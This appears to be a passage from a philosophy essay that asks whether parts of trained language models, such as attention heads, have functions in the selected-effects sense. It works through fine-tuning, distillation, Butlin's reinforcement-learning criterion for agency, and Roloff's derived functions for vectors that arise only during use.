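Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, but on this view their function is flight if recent selection has maintained them because they help animals fly. The view also explains why vestigial traits have lost their functions. The second condition, read literally, excludes networks, but we can still ask what a similar restriction would imply for them.

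Whether a frozen model keeps its functions depends on what "recent" means, which Godfrey-Smith doesn't define. If it meant a fixed number of years, the model would eventually lose its functions even though nothing in it had changed. Griffiths, who holds a similar view, uses the time a useless trait would take to deteriorate noticeably, given the mutation rate. Nothing in a frozen model deteriorates, so by that measure its training would always count as recent.

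We can apply Griffiths's definition to fine-tuning by calculating how much a useless head would deteriorate. Suppose that fine-tuning lasts 2,000 steps, with a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. A weight that the loss does nothing to maintain is multiplied by 0.99999 at each step, so it loses only 2% of its size by the end and would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Since a useless head would hardly have deteriorated, pre-training still counts as recent, though it would not after a much longer period of fine-tuning.

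If a head still has almost the same weights after fine-tuning has gone on that long, what the modern history view implies about its function depends on why they haven't changed.

- **The head was useful and already well adjusted.** Suppose that the token it copies comes next in 60% of cases, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.6. The average slope of the loss is then zero, so the updates cancel out, but they would push the head back if it drifted. This is a fair equivalent of selection that maintains a trait, so the head keeps its function.
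- **The head never affected the loss.** If the developers used no weight decay, its weights stayed the same although nothing supported them. The head has become vestigial and loses its function.
- **The developers locked the head's weights.** Some methods of fine-tuning train only a small set of added weights. The head may contribute to every answer, but no variation was possible, so there was no recent selection for anything it does.

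The last case is a version of Schwartz's main objection to the modern history view. A useful trait may persist because no heritable alternatives have arisen lately, or because selection has eliminated the alternatives for reasons unrelated to that use. Birds with feathers that are slightly worse for flying might die of cold before they try to fly. Biologists studied the mouse gene *Syk* for its role in the immune system, but most mice without it died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels hadn't developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels. Fine-tuning might likewise preserve an early head in a network because one circuit needs it, although pre-training strengthened it for its contribution to another circuit.

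Griffiths's version can partly meet the objection, because it also counts selection that would have happened if mutations had been as common as usual. We could ask whether the loss would have maintained the locked head if its weights had been free to change. On Schwartz's "continuing usefulness" account, a trait has the function of doing F if selection favoured it for doing F at any time in the past and doing F has recently contributed importantly to survival and reproduction. If we replace survival and reproduction with low loss, the locked head keeps its function and the vestigial one loses it.

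This handles fine-tuning well, but, like the propensity account, it makes a frozen model's functions depend on what users type. An induction head would eventually lose its function if users entered only staff lists. Griffiths's way of measuring time seems better for frozen models.

Fine-tuning can also keep a part because of a new effect. Suppose pre-training strengthened a head because it copied names, and raters now reward answers that repeat the user's phrases. If fine-tuning strengthens the head because it repeats phrases, the head acquires that function as well. On Millikan's theory it can have both functions indefinitely, whereas on the modern history view it keeps the older one only if copying names still helps explain why training keeps the head.

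### Distilled networks and goals

*Distillation* trains a new network, the student, to match the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. The student often starts from its own random weights, and then none of its heads descends from the teacher's. If such a student develops an induction head, that head gets its function from the student's training rather than inheriting it from the teacher.

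The student's head may even have functions that the teacher's lacks. In ordinary pre-training, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is *p* − *r*, where *p* is the model's probability for the token and *r* is the proportion of cases in which it comes next. In distillation the slope is *p* − *t*, where *t* is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher's head promotes commas as a by-product of copying names, so that the teacher gives commas a probability of 12% where they come next 10% of the time. If the student gives them 10%, the slope is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, and training strengthens whatever in the student promotes commas. The teacher's by-product thus becomes a selected effect in the student.

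Butlin discusses a similar case in which the teacher learned from rewards. One of his examples of reinforcement learning is *Q-learning*, in which a system estimates the total reward, Q(s, a), that it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player can pick up either a pebble, which earns 1 and ends the game, or a key, which earns nothing but lets the player open a chest worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error. Once the system has opened the chest, its estimate for opening it is 10. The next time it picks up the key, its estimate for taking the key becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than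 the pebble's 1. The system therefore learns to take the key because the key leads to the chest.

Engineers could then record this system's choices and train a second network to reproduce them by supervised learning. The training data would say only that "take the key" is the correct output at the start of the game. The two networks might play identically, but Butlin argues that only the first is an agent with goals. On his criterion, an entity is an agent if and only if

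1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning;
2. this process is influenced by information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

The mimic meets only the first condition. Its parts can have functions because feedback stabilised them, but it doesn't have the goal of opening the chest. The original keeps its goals after engineers freeze it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

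File duplication is a problem for this distinction. A duplicate of the original system presumably has the same goals, or else moving a system to another computer would destroy them. But the duplicate, like the mimic, has never learned anything from rewards. Both take the key because an earlier system learned what it leads to, and neither would take it if the chest had always been empty. Butlin says that the key's value explains the mimic's outputs only through the origin of the training data. But it likewise explains the duplicate's outputs only through the origin of the file.

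Butlin could reply that the duplicate preserves the internal structure that the original developed through reward, including the estimate of 9, while the mimic may produce the same choices in some other way. But then the difference would depend on the networks' present structure, and a mimic that happened to develop the same structure should have goals too. The same question would arise about a chatbot trained only to reproduce the answers of another chatbot that had learned from rewards.

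### States that arise only in use

Suppose a user types, "A dax is a small blue bird. This morning I saw a dax." If the model understands the definition, some of its heads add information about small blue birds to the vector for the second "dax". The word is new, so training never selected that vector, and the vector disappears when the model finishes processing the text. It therefore has no history of its own that could give it a function.

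The vector for "dax" can still have a derived function, which comes from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff makes this point about human concepts. Evolution may have given people a mechanism whose function is to form concepts of whatever they encounter, although it never selected anyone's concept of democracy. When somebody first hears about democracy, this mechanism produces a concept with the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracy. Similarly, if some attention heads have the function of carrying a word's definition to later uses of the word, the vector for "dax" has the derived function of helping later layers predict text about small blue birds. If the heads wrongly carried over "large", the vector would still have this function but fail to perform it.

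Garson objects that derived functions can't account for much novelty. A honeybee can vary the angle and speed of its dance, but no angle or speed would make the dance about communism. Roloff answers that this is a limit of bees, and that a mechanism with a more flexible function can have more varied products. A language model's heads are flexible in this way, since an induction head can copy any token.

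Capraru objects instead that direct and derived functions have different sources and so may not be functions in the same sense. Roloff replies that both depend on the same history of selection. He adds that the idea of derived functions doesn't depend on Millikan's requirement of copying. If persistence can give the heads functions, it can also give derived functions to what they produce.

A vector has a derived function only if the mechanism that produces it has a function itself. In a network that arose by chance, the vector for "dax" would be the same but would have no derived function. It would also have none in a trained network if the heads carry definitions only as a by-product of something else. Training could well have selected heads for carrying definitions, because ordinary text often introduces new names and technical terms and then uses them again. Researchers could test this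 by retraining the model without such passages and checking whether the same mechanism still forms.
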